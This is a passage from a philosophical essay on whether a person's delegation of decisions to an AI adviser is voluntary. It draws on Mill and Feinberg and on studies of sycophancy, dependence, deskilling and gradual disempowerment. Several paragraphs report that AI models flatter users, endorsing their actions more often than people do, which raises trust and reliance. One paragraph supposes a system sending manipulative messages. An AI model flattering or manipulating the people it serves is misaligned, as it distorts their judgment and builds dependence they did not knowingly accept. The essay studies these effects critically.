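### When the AI influences the choice to use it

Mill's concern about promoters of gambling applies more strongly to an AI adviser, because the person deciding how far to trust it may talk to it every day.

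Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They then had 800 participants discuss a conflict from their own lives with a flattering model or a less agreeable one. Those who talked to the flattering model were 25 per cent more convinced they were in the right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

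The effect can last for weeks. In a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one. People normally preferred to take advice from close friends and family, but the flattering AI narrowed the gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It did so mainly by making people feel understood, not by making them more certain of their views.

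Even an AI that isn't designed to flatter can change whom people want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute chat. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The AI had this effect even on people who had first asked for a human.

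The same paper reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among those assigned to personal topics, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6 to 72.3 per cent. People could choose both. Among those assigned to impersonal topics, neither share changed much. The trial measured stated preferences and did not track whom people actually turned to.

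These results show that using AI changes people's preferences, but not that the new preferences are nonvoluntary. Many participants found the AI more supportive than they had expected. Someone who tries a restaurant, likes it and goes back has learned something, and her second visit is voluntary. But flattery can mislead people about the thing they are judging. If Anna trusts an AI adviser only because it tells her she is always right, she is mistaken about how good its advice is. On Feinberg's account, that mistake makes the choices she bases on it less voluntary. Arneson would ask whether she had a fair chance to avoid the mistake. A clear warning from the company might have given her that chance.

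*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that consenting to AI often reduces a person's later autonomy in ways she cannot fully appreciate when she consents. This is a good reason to be cautious about handing decisions to AI permanently. It is not a good reason to reject all delegation, since the same argument would count equally against marrying or choosing a career.

A screener also can't rely on Anna's satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. The interviewer should be independent of the company, and Anna should answer without the assistant's help. She might also have to hear from an adviser who disagrees with the assistant, or spend a few weeks without it before deciding. These checks would work best before she has relied on it for years, because no interview can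 recover the preferences she would have had without it.

### A right to leave that no one can use

Anna's delegation is voluntary partly because she can end it. But if she has forgotten how to manage her money, her right to end it may be of little use. The law and the slaveholder keep a slave from leaving, whereas Anna would keep delegating because she could not cope alone. In both cases, staying in the arrangement is no longer good evidence that the person wants to.

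Experiments show that AI help can quickly reduce how well people do without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then took it away without warning. On the next three problems, those who had used it solved 57 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who had worked alone. The researchers had excluded more weak participants from the group without AI than from the group with it, which may have exaggerated the difference. When they corrected this in a second experiment with 667 recruits, those who had used AI solved 71 per cent and those who had worked alone solved 77 per cent.

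How well people later did seemed to depend on how they had used the assistant. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the decline. But in a randomised study, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving learners feedback on their own thinking made them ask for fewer complete answers and do better alone.

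These studies measured effects over short periods. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions uses single sessions, so it cannot show whether the effects last. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) acknowledges that surveys linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking don't establish that anyone's skills declined.

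Longer-term evidence from doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel is mixed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found a potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The drop may have had other causes, such as a change in the patients.

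Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found growths of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards, not a significant difference. The less experienced doctors did no worse afterwards either. In both countries the AI only pointed out possible growths and the doctors did the examining, so neither study shows what happens to someone who stops making a kind of decision altogether.

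Losing a skill does not make the original delegation nonvoluntary. Anna may know, and not mind, that her grasp of finance will fade. She may also be able to leave without recovering it, by hiring an accountant or switching to another system. The loss is more serious if she can no longer judge whether the system is serving her well, because she then cannot tell when to leave.

A yearly review could therefore test whether Anna can still get out. She might have to explain her finances in outline, go without the system for a week, or name someone who could take over. If she can do none of these, a soft paternalist still has no right to make her take lessons. But her delegation is no longer revocable in practice, so it needs the more fully voluntary consent that an irreversible transfer requires. *Brainrot* (2026) says that people lose skills gradually, with no fixed end point, so the review would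 have to draw a somewhat arbitrary line.

### Effects on people who never agreed

Anna can consent only to what happens to her. If the system mismanages her daughter's inheritance or sends her husband manipulative messages, the matter she delegated was not self-regarding, and her consent could not license the harm, however thoroughly her state of mind was tested. She also remains accountable for the harm, as Feinberg's voluntary slave does for his own acts.

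Other effects come from many people's choices combined. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society without any sudden takeover by AI. As AI replaces people at work, in culture and in government, institutions depend less on them and have less reason to serve their interests. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the same process as a build-up of local, often rational decisions to delegate to AI. A firm that replaces its managers with AI may benefit, and so may each rival that does the same, while people in general lose influence they never agreed to give up.

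This argument is about where current trends could lead rather than influence already lost, and critics have challenged several of its steps. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers this outcome about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by extreme concentration of power or by AI with the wrong goals, and asks whether society could deal with the problems as they emerge. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the argument assumes institutions already serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions such scenarios because they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

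If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the harm principle gives the state a non-paternalist reason to act, but that doesn't mean the state may stop Anna. Her delegation makes almost no difference to society, and a clerk who loses his job to a cheaper AI system is much like Mill's unsuccessful examination candidate. The case for interference is stronger when people lose all means of protecting their interests, and rules for banks, large employers and government departments would address that loss more directly than a test of Anna's consent.

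Widespread delegation can also make individual consent less free. If every employer expects work at the speed of AI, Anna's colleague may have to hand over his decisions or lose his job. Like the petitioners in Virginia, he could pass any test of understanding and still be acting under pressure. A whole people's surrender of self-government is a separate matter. Slater (2025) argues in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that an autonomous society must authorise certain decisions itself, and no citizen can give that authority on behalf of the rest.
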